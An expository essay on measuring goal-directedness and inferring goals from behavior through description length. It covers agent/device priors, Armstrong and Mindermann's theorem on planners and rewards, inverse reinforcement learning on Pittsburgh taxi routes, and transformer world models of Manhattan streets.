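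The short list of goals also favors the agent description. Naming one of four balloons takes two bits. If any of 200 cells could be the target, naming one would take 7.6 bits, and the odds favoring an agent for the straight path could fall from 940:1 to as little as 19:1. The list also leaves out goals that might have fitted the other paths. Adding a goal of avoiding walls would hardly help the agent description of the wall-following triangle, though Orseau and colleagues admit that one is tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls". In an open cell, three or four moves avoid the walls equally well, so the goal doesn't determine which one the triangle will make.

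The devices are weak opponents in one respect, because their predictions don't depend on where the triangle is. A person's habits usually do depend on the place, like "at the bakery, go left". Suppose the triangle repeats one faultless 20-step route to a balloon, and ten of the cells on the way offer two equally good moves. The agent mixture needs ln 2 nats at each of these cells on every walk, because it never learns which of the two moves the triangle prefers, whereas a table with one entry per cell does. By the same formulas, the table needs 27.7 nats for the first walk and the agent mixture 11.4, but from the twenty-first walk on, the table needs fewer nats in total. By the hundredth walk, the totals are 242 nats for the table and 702 for the agent mixture. Such ties could not arise in the loop-free maze with 400 cells, but they are common in a town.

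The agent mixture also assumes that the triangle knows the grid. If the triangle walked toward a place where it wrongly expected a balloon, it would look like a bad agent or a device. McGregor and colleagues instead attribute beliefs and goals together, including even beliefs about surroundings quite unlike the real ones. This accommodates mistaken agents but allows many more interpretations of any path.

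The balloons never move, so none of the six paths tests the two descriptions under changed conditions. If the experimenter moved the magenta balloon to the other side of the grid halfway through, the agent mixture would predict a turn, while the device mixture's predictions would stay the same until a different kind of cell appeared in front of the triangle. The observer could learn more from one such experiment than from a longer record of the same walk.

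Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that no refinement will make goal-directedness an objective quantity, and that a measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason they give is that goals have no natural level of detail. Winning a tennis match and winning it in under a given number of minutes are different goals, but the same play may serve both. The same is true of reaching the balloon and reaching it within 40 moves. Another reason is that a triangle alone in a grid is unusually simple. If two mice are after the same cheese, a mouse that moves away from it may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. Working out the best moves also takes exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they call their own definition of agency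 relative. But as with Jones and Brown, it is still a matter of fact which of two descriptions is shorter in a given language.

### A planner among the devices

The 24 contexts kept the two families distinct, because a table of that kind cannot search a grid. Orseau and colleagues also consider the most general choice, a simplicity-weighted prior over all programs. Ray Solomonoff introduced this prior in 1964, and a mixture weighted by it learns very well. If some program describes the behavior, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that program's by at most the program's length in bits, however long the record.

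But the family of all programs also includes planners, among them an *interpreter* that takes a description of a goal and computes what an agent with that goal would do. If the interpreter is c bits long, every agent with a goal of ℓ bits also appears among the devices as a program of about c + ℓ bits. The device mixture can therefore never fall more than c bits behind the agent mixture, so the odds in favor of "agent" can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the record of purposeful behavior. With an interpreter of 30 bits, "agent" could not have led by 49.3 bits for the triangle that changed goals.

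The reverse also holds if the agent family includes all goals that a program can define. McGregor and colleagues prove that any deterministic behavior is the only optimal behavior for some goal and set of beliefs, including, if necessary, the belief that any other move would ruin everything. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they therefore doubt that the method Orseau and colleagues propose can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents. But such a goal has to contain the rule that generates the behavior, so describing it takes about as many bits as describing the rule, plus a constant.

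This result is less damaging to the argument about goals than it may seem, because a predictor with a simplicity-weighted prior over programs doesn't need a separate family of agents. If "planner plus goal" is the shortest program that reproduces the triangle's path, it gets most of the weight, and the predictions are the same whether the observer classifies the program as an agent or a device. However, the predictor can no longer get a large probability of agency by comparing the families. It has to check whether the programs with the most weight contain a planner.

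The speed prior restores the difference between the families because it also penalizes running time. In a simple form, each doubling of the running time adds one bit. A planner among the devices now incurs a penalty for its search, so the interpreter is no longer enough to keep devices within a fixed number of bits of agents.

If only devices are penalized for computation, however, the comparison favors agents. Suppose a reactive rule takes 30 bits to write and runs for about 1,000 steps. As a device, it counts as 30 + 10 = 40 bits, with the extra 10 for running time. Restated as the goal "do what this rule says", it takes little more than 30 bits, because the agent's computation isn't counted. The rule would then look like an agent at odds of up to 1,000 to 1. If each bit of the goal counts double, as Orseau and colleagues suggest, the restated rule counts as 60 bits, 20 more than the device,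 so it is classified as a device. A 5-bit goal rises only to 10.

They offer the factor of two as an example and don't derive it. It fails when a rule runs so long that its computing time adds more bits than its text. A 30-bit rule that runs for 2^40 steps would count as 70 bits as a device but only 60 as a goal. Counting the planner's own search in the goal's total would address the cause of the problem, but it would give up some of the advantage that made goals attractive.

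### Later measures

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with pure chance rather than with a family of devices. In their main experiment, an agent crosses a 4-by-10 grid from one corner to another, past a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. They enlarged the target area step by step and computed the best policy each time. Measured goal-directedness toward the full target area fell as the area grew, although every policy was optimal. A large target is easy to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that something aimed at it. When the measure could use any goal, the score stayed high, because the policies always headed for the nearest squares of the target, and a goal covering only those squares predicted them well. The same would apply to a balloon that filled a quarter of the triangle's grid.

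*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a ratio that does not require specifying a particular goal. The ratio is the probability that solving for a randomly drawn reward function produces a given policy, divided by the probability that picking moves at random produces it. They estimated it with a classifier trained on 10,000 small decision problems, half of them solved and half filled with random moves. The most useful clue was whether a policy contained moves that leave the system where it is, which purposeful policies tended to avoid. This clue alone would not separate a circling triangle from one on its way to a balloon, since both keep moving. In a further test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 moves in each policy for a taxi game so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but their classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the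 originals.

A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. The triangle that took 66 steps may have strongly wanted the blue balloon but planned poorly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) therefore compares a system's performance with what its abilities would allow. On its scale, 1 means full use of those abilities and 0 means random performance, so a system that is bad at measuring blocks can build a mediocre tower and still score 1.

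Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, do without goals and planners altogether. They look for five marks of intentional action in the statistics of actions and surroundings:

- the surroundings leave the next action uncertain;
- the system acts as it does despite cues that made the action less likely;
- past actions carry information about the next one;
- no single event predicts the next action;
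- many events taken together do predict it.

They have not yet tested the account on data. They offer only a table of expected scores, in which planning systems score highest on most of the marks and random and reflex systems score lowest.

When the triangle circles in open space, the cell ahead is always empty, so it doesn't help predict the next move. The four moves are equally frequent, which gives the highest possible uncertainty, two bits. The last move completely determines the next, which gives the highest possible score for memory, also two bits. No single event adds anything. The triangle thus shows three of the five marks, even though Orseau and colleagues' formula classes it as a device at 290 million to 1. It lacks the other two because nothing distracts it and it doesn't respond to its surroundings as a whole. Pandžić and colleagues insist that no single mark is enough, but they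 don't say how many are, or how to weigh a high score on one against a low score on another. Description length at least measures both sides of the comparison in the same unit.

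## A theorem on inferring goals from behavior by simplicity alone

Any behavior maximizes some utility function, a way of scoring outcomes by how much the actor wants them. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer if the actual results of its twitches score 1 and everything else scores 0. The example comes from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to him, extends it to every object in the universe. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly points out that whatever a system has done, some utility function ranks that history above all others. So showing that a goal fits some behavior does not by itself explain the behavior.

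The reply to Shah proposes that a goal counts only if it shortens the description. A program can predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that models the world, works out the results of every possible twitch and picks the one with the highest score would be longer and predict no better. The reply therefore calls a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as maximizing something. It also offers a looser test, which counts a system as goal-directed if treating it this way is the observer's best way of predicting it. Shah objected that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. His objection works against the looser test but not the first, because the length of the shortest program does not depend on what the laptop's owner knows about computers.

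*Goals and short descriptions* notes that most lookup tables are incompressible, so few policies have short descriptions. In the maze of 400 cells, a full table of moves took 800 bits, and by Kraft's inequality at most one such table in 1,024 has a description ten or more bits shorter. A short goal that reproduces a long table is therefore a real discovery about the behavior. But it may still be the wrong goal, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

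### Planners and rewards

Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. It represents wants as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. One of the field's original motives was compression. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote in a founding paper that the reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy. Most methods assume that people act optimally or make only random errors. Since people also make systematic errors, Armstrong and Mindermann treat the planner as unknown too.

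A planner p is any function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill and biases. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

Suppose a commuter passes a newsagent's, a bakery and a church on her way to the station, and at each she either walks on or goes in. Her policy is "on, in, on". Every pair below produces this policy, but a helper trying to serve her reward function would act very differently under each.

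| Planner | Reward | What the helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the way, but gives in to the smell of bread | Catching the train | Steer her past the bakery |
| Plans perfectly | Catching the train and buying bread | Let her stop |
| Does "on, in, on" whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in "on, in, on", 0 for others | Make her repeat these actions |
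| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in "on, in, on", 0 for others | Make her do the opposite |
| Gives in to the smell of bread, and otherwise plans to get as little reward as possible | Missing the train | Make her miss it |

Most people would accept one of the first two readings. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three *degenerate*. The *indifferent* planner ignores the reward, the *greedy* planner maximizes a reward for doing exactly what the commuter does, and the *anti-greedy* planner minimizes the negative of that reward. The last pair negates both the planner and the reward of the first. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.

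Behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function, because for every reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, even if only by ignoring the reward function. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap in reward between its best and worst policies, and let M be that gap. If the helper's policy earns x less than the best policy under R, it earns M − x less than the best under −R. At least one of these shortfalls is M/2 or more. Since the commuter's behavior is compatible with both R and −R, the helper cannot rule out a shortfall of at least M/2, which is half the largest possible.

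### Why the degenerate pairs are among the shortest

There is an argument that a simplicity-weighted prior cannot remove such absurd readings, even though it seems like a natural way to do so. Let K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The argument has three steps.

1. A program that outputs a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if one adds the instruction "apply the planner to the reward". If this instruction takes a bits, then K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a for every compatible pair.
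2. The shortest program for the policy can be turned into each degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, one adds "ignore the reward and run this program" and a reward of zero. For the greedy planner, the reward function runs the program and returns 1 if its action matches the one in question, and 0 otherwise. The planner itself is a short loop that compares the actions and keeps the best. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs. If these additions take at most b bits, each degenerate pair takes at most K(π) + b.
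3. Together, the two inequalities show that each degenerate pair takes at most K(p, R) + a + b bits, whatever the compatible pair (p, R). No reading of the policy, however sensible, can be more than a + b bits shorter.

The constant a + b depends on the programming language but not on the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if such constants are small in it. They concede that one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-symbol name and every other pair has an enormously long one.

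The proof shows only that degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than sensible ones, not that they are shorter. Under a simplicity-weighted prior, even a slight difference in length can make a large difference in probability. Suppose that in the maze example, the additions that make a pair degenerate take 30 bits. After one goal, the corridor rule describes the walker's moves in 95 bits, and a degenerate pair built around that rule takes 125. The goal and planner take 2,009, so the degenerate pair is far more probable. After 24 goals, the goals and planner are the shortest description in the comparison, at 2,207 bits. A degenerate pair built around them takes 2,237, which makes it about a billion times less probable.

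More data cannot increase that lead. After 100 goals, the goals and planner are more than 6,600 bits shorter than the corridor rule, but still only 30 bits shorter than the degenerate pair, which contains the same goals and planner. The sensible pair's simplicity ranking therefore depends on whether it is the shortest, or very nearly the shortest, program for the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for people the sensible pair is longer than the policy's shortest program, though they describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. One argument is that human bias is complicated. In an experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the size of such effects in every situation. But any program for the policy must reproduce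 them too, since they change what people do, so the complexity of bias does not show that the sensible pair is longer.

A more persuasive argument is that dividing a policy into wants and mistakes involves choices that the policy doesn't determine, and people make them differently. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviors. People also disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when an experimenter argued with them. If a thousand readings of one person each seem sensible to somebody, specifying one of them takes about ten bits beyond those needed for the policy. One of the thousand might still be the simplest, but there is no obvious reason why it should be the one she would endorse.

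They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior and have failed. This failure is evidence that the search is hard, but a short program can exist and still be hard to find. The shortest program for a person may also have no parts that correspond to a planner and a reward, in which case the question of which pair it contains has no answer.

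Reversing both signs causes a harder problem. "Choose the action with the highest score" and "choose the action with the lowest score" are about equally long, so the prior may not favor one over the other by even 30 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only with the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are negatives of each other, and the two algorithms the paper gives for her differ only in how she estimates her chances and in the direction of one inequality.

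Counting computation as well as length does not help. The indifferent planner runs the policy only once. The greedy planner runs it for every action it checks, but a slightly longer version can recognize a reward of this form and also run the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of only one part of the pair does not help either, because the indifferent planner comes with the simplest possible reward, and the greedy planner is itself about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring both parts to be equally complex would exclude both pairs, but a planner that is indifferent in half of the situations and greedy in the rest could get around this rule.

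### Goals and beliefs without errors

McGregor and colleagues reach a similar result by assuming an optimal planner and allowing any surroundings that the system might believe itself to be in, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann keep the surroundings fixed and allow any planner. McGregor and colleagues call a model of such surroundings a *teleo-environment*. After each action, it returns a sensor reading and a signal, hidden from the system, that indicates whether the system has succeeded. The system's goal is to maximize the probability of succeeding at least once. A single model thus specifies both what the system believes and what it wants.

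Every system is optimal for some teleo-environment, since we can always attribute to the system the belief that nothing it does matters. A teleo-environment is more informative if the system's policy is the only optimal one for it. Every deterministic policy has such a teleo-environment, and McGregor and colleagues prove that no other policy does. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, each policy in it must be optimal too, so the mixture is not the only optimal policy.

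The theorem covers the twitching robot, a stone and a chess program, so having a reading that makes its policy the only optimal one does not distinguish an agent from anything else. The reading isn't unique either, since very different goals and beliefs can single out the same policy. The theorem's result for noisy actors is also slightly odd, because at least one reading singles out the policy of a music box, but none singles out the policy of a commuter who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good streets. McGregor and colleagues' framework has no way to say which readings are better or more natural, which they regard as a limitation. They suspect that the solution involves limits on what an actor can remember and compute. Under such limits, chance can be part of a uniquely best policy, as in the problem of an absent-minded driver who must decide at each exit whether to turn off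 but can't remember how many exits he has passed.

They also show how the attributed beliefs should change over time. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on the first step, but cannot tell whether it has succeeded. If it succeeds, action A would make it succeed again, and if it fails, only action B gives it another chance. An observer who updated in the ordinary way would attribute to the system 90% confidence that A will work, and might expect it to choose A. But the system gains nothing from a second success, so the optimal action is B. To keep the reading consistent, the observer has to update the attributed beliefs as if the system had not yet succeeded, even if it has. The beliefs in a reading that predicts well can therefore differ from those the evidence supports.

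### What remains of the compression argument

The theorem shows that a predictor cannot infer what a person wants from the shortest program for her behavior alone. Even after finding that program, it needs some further basis for treating one part as her goal and another as her mistakes.

The theorem does not affect the upper bound from the first step of the proof. Describing a policy takes no more bits than describing its goal, surroundings and planner, plus a constant for running the planner on the other two. Since 2,207 bits of goals and planner reproduce the walker's moves through the maze, the shortest program for those moves cannot be much longer. A Solomonoff mixture learning to predict the walker would then lose at most slightly more than 2,207 bits in total, however many moves it had to predict. This bound is enough to support the compression argument's conclusion that goals help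 a predictor.

The theorem also does not make predictions worse where the pairs agree. Compatible pairs all give the same policy by definition, so a predictor that divides its weight among them makes the same forecast as one that puts all its weight on the right pair. A degenerate pair built around a program makes the same predictions as the program in new situations. If the program contains a planner that would use a hole in the maze wall, the degenerate pair predicts the shortcut too.

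In practice, an observer sees only some of the situations that a policy covers, and pairs that agree on those can disagree on the rest. Suppose the bakery installs a fan that removes the smell of bread. If the commuter had a weakness for the smell, she will now walk past, but if she wanted bread, she will still go in. Alice's motive would also show if she knew that Bob held the two tens. She would fold if she wanted money and call if she wanted to flatter him. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we would learn about a human Alice this way, but they point out that we already make many assumptions when we interpret other people's behavior. For example, we assume that she has the same motive in both hands.

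### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition of goal-directedness that excludes contrived goals. Simply requiring the goal and beliefs to be much shorter than the policy doesn't work, because of the upper bound. If a fixed program can compute the best policy for a goal and a set of beliefs, that policy can't take many more bits than they do. Her definition therefore asks how complex a policy has to be to do as well as the observed one. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ about the surroundings such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, by U and ζ, satisfies

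K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, and D measures how far the beliefs ζ depart from it. If the goal takes 50 bits, the beliefs add another 100, and no policy shorter than 1,000 bits does as well, then g can be as high as 850. The upper bound does not rule out such values, because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable and no program can work out the best policy for beliefs close to it. In another version, Kosoy replaces K with a measure that also counts running time and memory. A chess program could then score highly because the goal of checkmate is short to describe, while any program that plays as well in the time available may have to be much longer.

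The degenerate readings get scores near zero or below. A reward for doing exactly what π does takes about as many bits as π, so it leaves nothing for g. With a reward of zero, every policy does equally well, including the shortest. With the signs reversed, π does as badly as possible, so any policy does at least as well. The term D penalizes dogmatic beliefs, such as the belief that any departure from the policy would be disastrous.

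Kosoy's definition succeeds partly because it assumes that an actor's behavior tends to promote its goals. That assumption is sensible, but it does not follow from simplicity, which cannot distinguish the actor from its mirror image. The definition also does little to settle whether the commuter's goal includes bread. Including it adds a few bits to the goal and a few to a policy that serves it, so the two sensible readings get similar scores. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is intelligent enough, all the goals for which it scores highly are best served by nearly the same behavior. She later said she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, though another version might hold.

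### More surroundings and more assumptions

Recent work on inverse reinforcement learning mostly assumes a known planner, and even then behavior does not determine the reward. It usually assumes that people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reviews a proof that the behavior of such a person reveals her reward only up to a *potential*, which assigns a number to every place. Her behavior stays the same, whatever the numbers are, if each move's reward is changed by adding the number of the place she reaches, discounted like any other future reward, and subtracting the number of the place she leaves.

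One of the rewards that fit equally well is built from the policy itself. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that rewarding each action with the logarithm of its probability always reproduces the observed behavior. If the commuter goes into the bakery on three days out of four, going in earns log₂(3/4) = −0.42 and walking on earns log₂(1/4) = −2. Raising 2 to these powers gives back 3/4 and 1/4. The probabilities at each place add up to one, so every place has a future value of zero and the commuter has nothing to plan for. These rewards are the log losses with a minus sign, so under them the commuter's goal is to be predictable to someone who already knows her habits.

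This resembles the greedy degenerate pair and has the same defect when conditions change. If someone knocked a hole through a wall of the maze, a planner rewarded for reaching the goal cell would go through it. The logarithmic reward would penalize the walker for trying, because the walker had rarely or never moved in that direction before.

Data from several environments can help if the planner is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a reward inferred from several environments is good enough to use in a new one, even if it isn't fully identified, provided the environments differ enough in where actions lead. The condition is that their transition matrices, which list the probability of getting from one state to another, are linearly independent. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similarly modest aim for games. It shows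 that observing one fixed pair of strategies can leave too few equations to determine a player's reward, and it looks instead for a reward that approximately preserves how that player responds to the other player.

When the planner is unknown, even complete data from every environment are not enough, because one can include the environment in the description of the situation, treat all the behavior as a single large policy, and build the same degenerate pairs from it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They note that people often agree when they judge one another irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions. The assumptions could be simple. For example, assuming that people rarely choose what they like least would rule out that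 the commuter is trying to miss her train, but it would not settle whether she wants the bread.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the theorem and tries to learn the assumptions from examples. It trains a model to map behavior directly to rewards, using tasks whose rewards are known or easy to label. If those tasks include people who say they want to skip the bakery and go in anyway, the model can learn to recognize that kind of weakness in someone else. But the method relies on whoever supplied the labels to distinguish wants from mistakes, and it assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes on unlabeled tasks.

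## Taxi drivers' routes

Taxi drivers go somewhere different on almost every trip, through a road network with too many turns to list, so their routes are a practical test of whether stating a goal shortens a description. Ng and Russell, who founded inverse reinforcement learning with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), claimed that the reward function, and not the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). If they are right, a driver's reward function should take fewer bits to state than the driver's policy, and it should still apply when conditions change, such as when the destination is new or a road is closed.

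### Fitting costs to routes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior. For drivers, the reward is easier to think of as a set of penalties, such as so many seconds for each mile of side street and so many for each hard left turn. A program estimates these penalties, computes the routes they would lead to, compares those with the real routes and adjusts the estimates.

Real drivers don't always take the cheapest route, so the program also needs an allowance for errors. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the probability of a route fall exponentially with its cost:

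P(route) = e^(−cost) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−cost) over all routes between the same two points. Routes with equal costs are equally probable, and a route that costs one unit more is 2.7 times less probable. The log loss of a route, in nats, is its cost plus ln Z, so each extra unit of cost adds 1.44 bits.

The formula comes from the maximum-entropy rule, which is to assume no more than the data show. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the predicted routes for the same trips should have the same totals on average. Many sets of predictions would satisfy this. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives an absurd one in which the driver avoids the interstate and bridges on every trip but one, when he circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges. The maximum-entropy rule chooses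 the predictions that are as spread out as the totals allow. In training, the program lowers the reward for any kind of road it predicts too often and raises the reward for any kind it predicts too rarely. The theorem on planners and rewards implies that other rewards would fit the same routes, but one that works is enough for prediction.

### Twenty-five drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and his coauthors gave GPS loggers to 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for about three months. The loggers recorded about 13,000 trips, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The road network has more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves from one segment to the next.

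The first paper describes roads by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. After dropping trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, it fits one set of feature penalties, shared by all drivers, to a fifth of the remaining trips. It then predicts the other 7,403 routes from their starting points and destinations.

| Model | Distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
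|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Each turn scored locally | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin model finds costs that make the drivers' routes clearly better than others, and gives no probabilities. The local model gives each turn a probability based on the cost of the best route that follows it. When roads branch unevenly, this can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, but two of them share their first road. The local model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The split can be different on the way back from B to A. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third in both directions.

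The maximum-entropy model beats the local model by only 1.5 percentage points of distance, but by 1.06 nats, or 1.5 bits, per route. Over 7,403 routes that would be about 11,300 bits. I would not rely on this total, because the paper calls the scored routes withheld in one place and training routes in another, and its model assigns probability only to a fixed class of reasonably good routes. Both models plan a way to the destination, so the gap between them shows how much the allowance for errors matters and is not evidence for goals over habits.

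### Habits at the intersection

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* tests genuine surface descriptions of the same drivers' behavior. These are *Markov models*, which predict drivers' choices from what drivers did before in the same circumstances. One model defines the circumstances by the last few road segments, and another by the current segment and the part of the city where the trip will end. The test covers 55,725 decisions at intersections with more than one option. The log losses below are converted from nats to bits.

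| Predictor | Turns predicted correctly | Log loss per turn (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | 1.13 |
| Best model of recent roads | 86.2% | 0.46 |
| Best model of current road and destination area | 85.8% | 0.46 |
| Goal-based | 91.0% | 0.35 |
| Goal-based, with time of day and traffic | 93.2% | 0.29 |

Habits predict drivers' turns well. The better surface descriptions achieve 85% of the plain goal-based description's reduction in log loss over random guessing. Most turns are presumably easy to predict because most drivers on a given road go the same way, wherever they are headed.

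However, the surface descriptions could not make use of the destination. The second Markov model predicted 85.8% of turns when the whole city was a single destination area. When Ziebart and colleagues divided the city into 4 million cells, it predicted only 59.3%, because its training data contained very few drivers on the same road heading for the same cell. The junction table in the maze had the same weakness, since it needed new entries for every goal. A planner can use an exact destination even if no earlier trip went there.

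The goal-based description saves 0.11 bits per turn over the best habit, or about 6,350 bits over the whole test. At that rate, the savings would offset the length of a 2,000-bit planner, the size assumed for the maze, after about 17,500 turns. The gap is much wider for whole routes, since one wrong turn can make the rest of the predicted route wrong. The best Markov models matched 62.5% of the distance, the fastest route 72.5% and the goal-based description 82.6%.

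The fastest-route model predicts whole routes better than a large table of habits, even though it has no fitted preferences. It assumes only that drivers take the quickest way. This is a crude goal, and an earlier study of 102 drivers found that only 35% of their routes were the fastest.

Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is succinct also looks right for the model with 22 features. At 10 bits per weight, its preferences take 220 bits. A table listing one of three possible turns for each of 300,000 segments takes about 475,000 bits, although a real table would need entries only for roads that the taxis used. But the version that beat the Markov models is much longer, because it adds a separate cost for every road segment to capture whatever makes a particular street attractive or unpleasant. A penalty keeps these costs small, but they still form a table, and they could record some of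 the drivers' habits. Neither paper counts the bits needed to state its models.

The goal-based description in this test also includes each trip's destination without counting the bits needed to specify it. Specifying one of 300,000 segments takes 18 bits. The withheld trips have about 30 decisions each, so knowing the destination saves 3.4 bits per trip, or 5 with time and traffic. The surface description would need perhaps 6 more bits to specify when the trip stops, which the destination already implies. By this rough count, the goal-based description of a taxi trip is longer than the surface description unless the observer can narrow the likely destinations to about a thousand. For a commuter with five regular destinations, specifying one takes only 2.3 bits.

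An observer can infer a trip's approximate destination from the beginning of the route. After seeing 20% of a trip, the goal-based model's guess was off by an average of 5.8 kilometers, compared with 8.5 for the best Markov model. After 90%, the goal-based model's guess was still off by an average of 3.3 kilometers.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the method from these older experiments to road networks with hundreds of millions of states and reports routes 16–24% better in quality. The main obstacle was the amount of computation required. To reduce it, engineers can choose how far ahead to use a computationally demanding planner that allows for errors, and use a faster one beyond that point.

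### Detours in Manhattan

The designers of the Pittsburgh models built a planner into them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied what a network learns from routes alone. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides and used a program to compute routes between them. One set contained the shortest paths, a second contained the shortest paths after street lengths were randomly changed, and a third contained random walks. Each route was a list of compass directions, preceded by its origin and destination.

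The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next direction. The networks had 89 million or 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and followed the design of GPT-2, which was already dated in 2024. On ordinary rides, the turn they rated most likely was legal almost 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97% of origin and destination pairs that were not in its training data.

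Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of rides that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
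| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| None (planner with the true map) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shortest-path training routes average about 38 moves, so a 1% chance of diversion per move diverts at most about a third of rides of that length. Since the share of valid rides fell by 30 points, a single wrong turn must have ruined most of the rides it affected, whereas a human driver would have recovered by turning at the next corner.

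Suppose an observer describes the first network as a planner that wants to reach the destination, knows the streets and fails once in a hundred rides. This description is short and almost perfect for ordinary rides, and the observer could watch any number of them without discovering the problem. Ten rides with a 10% chance of detours would be enough to reveal it. About nine would fail, and correcting the planner description would take 60 bits, compared with only 5 for a description that used the actual failure rate.

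The network already predicted ordinary rides so well that a true planner would barely have reduced its log loss, so these rides put just as little pressure on training to produce one. The routes can be described briefly with a street map and a routine for finding shortest paths. Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in this data, so the map takes about 250,000 bits at 25 bits per street, and the routine adds little. The smaller network's parameters take over a billion bits at 16 bits each. Much of that may be redundant, but training evidently did not find the short program.

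The network trained on random walks was the most robust to detours, even though random walks are the least purposeful routes. A detour puts the taxi on streets and in positions that a sensible route to the destination would never include, and random walks cover these. Vafa and colleagues concluded that even this network had an incoherent map. When they drew the streets that its routes implied, some pointed in impossible directions or crossed over other streets. Routes from the true map with the same rate of random errors produced a much better drawing.

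### Inside the same networks

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reach a different conclusion about the map. From the internal activity of the network trained on random walks, they could recognize 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. From that activity and a legal move, they could also identify the next intersection 89% of the time. The map also affects what the network does. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination, the network usually chose the right move from the new position.

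They found that the network fails when it loses track of the current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at another intersection. In a test that forced the least likely legal turn three times out of four, 63.1% of rides reached the destination. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after each move raised this to 71.9%. So a network that fails a detour may still have a map.

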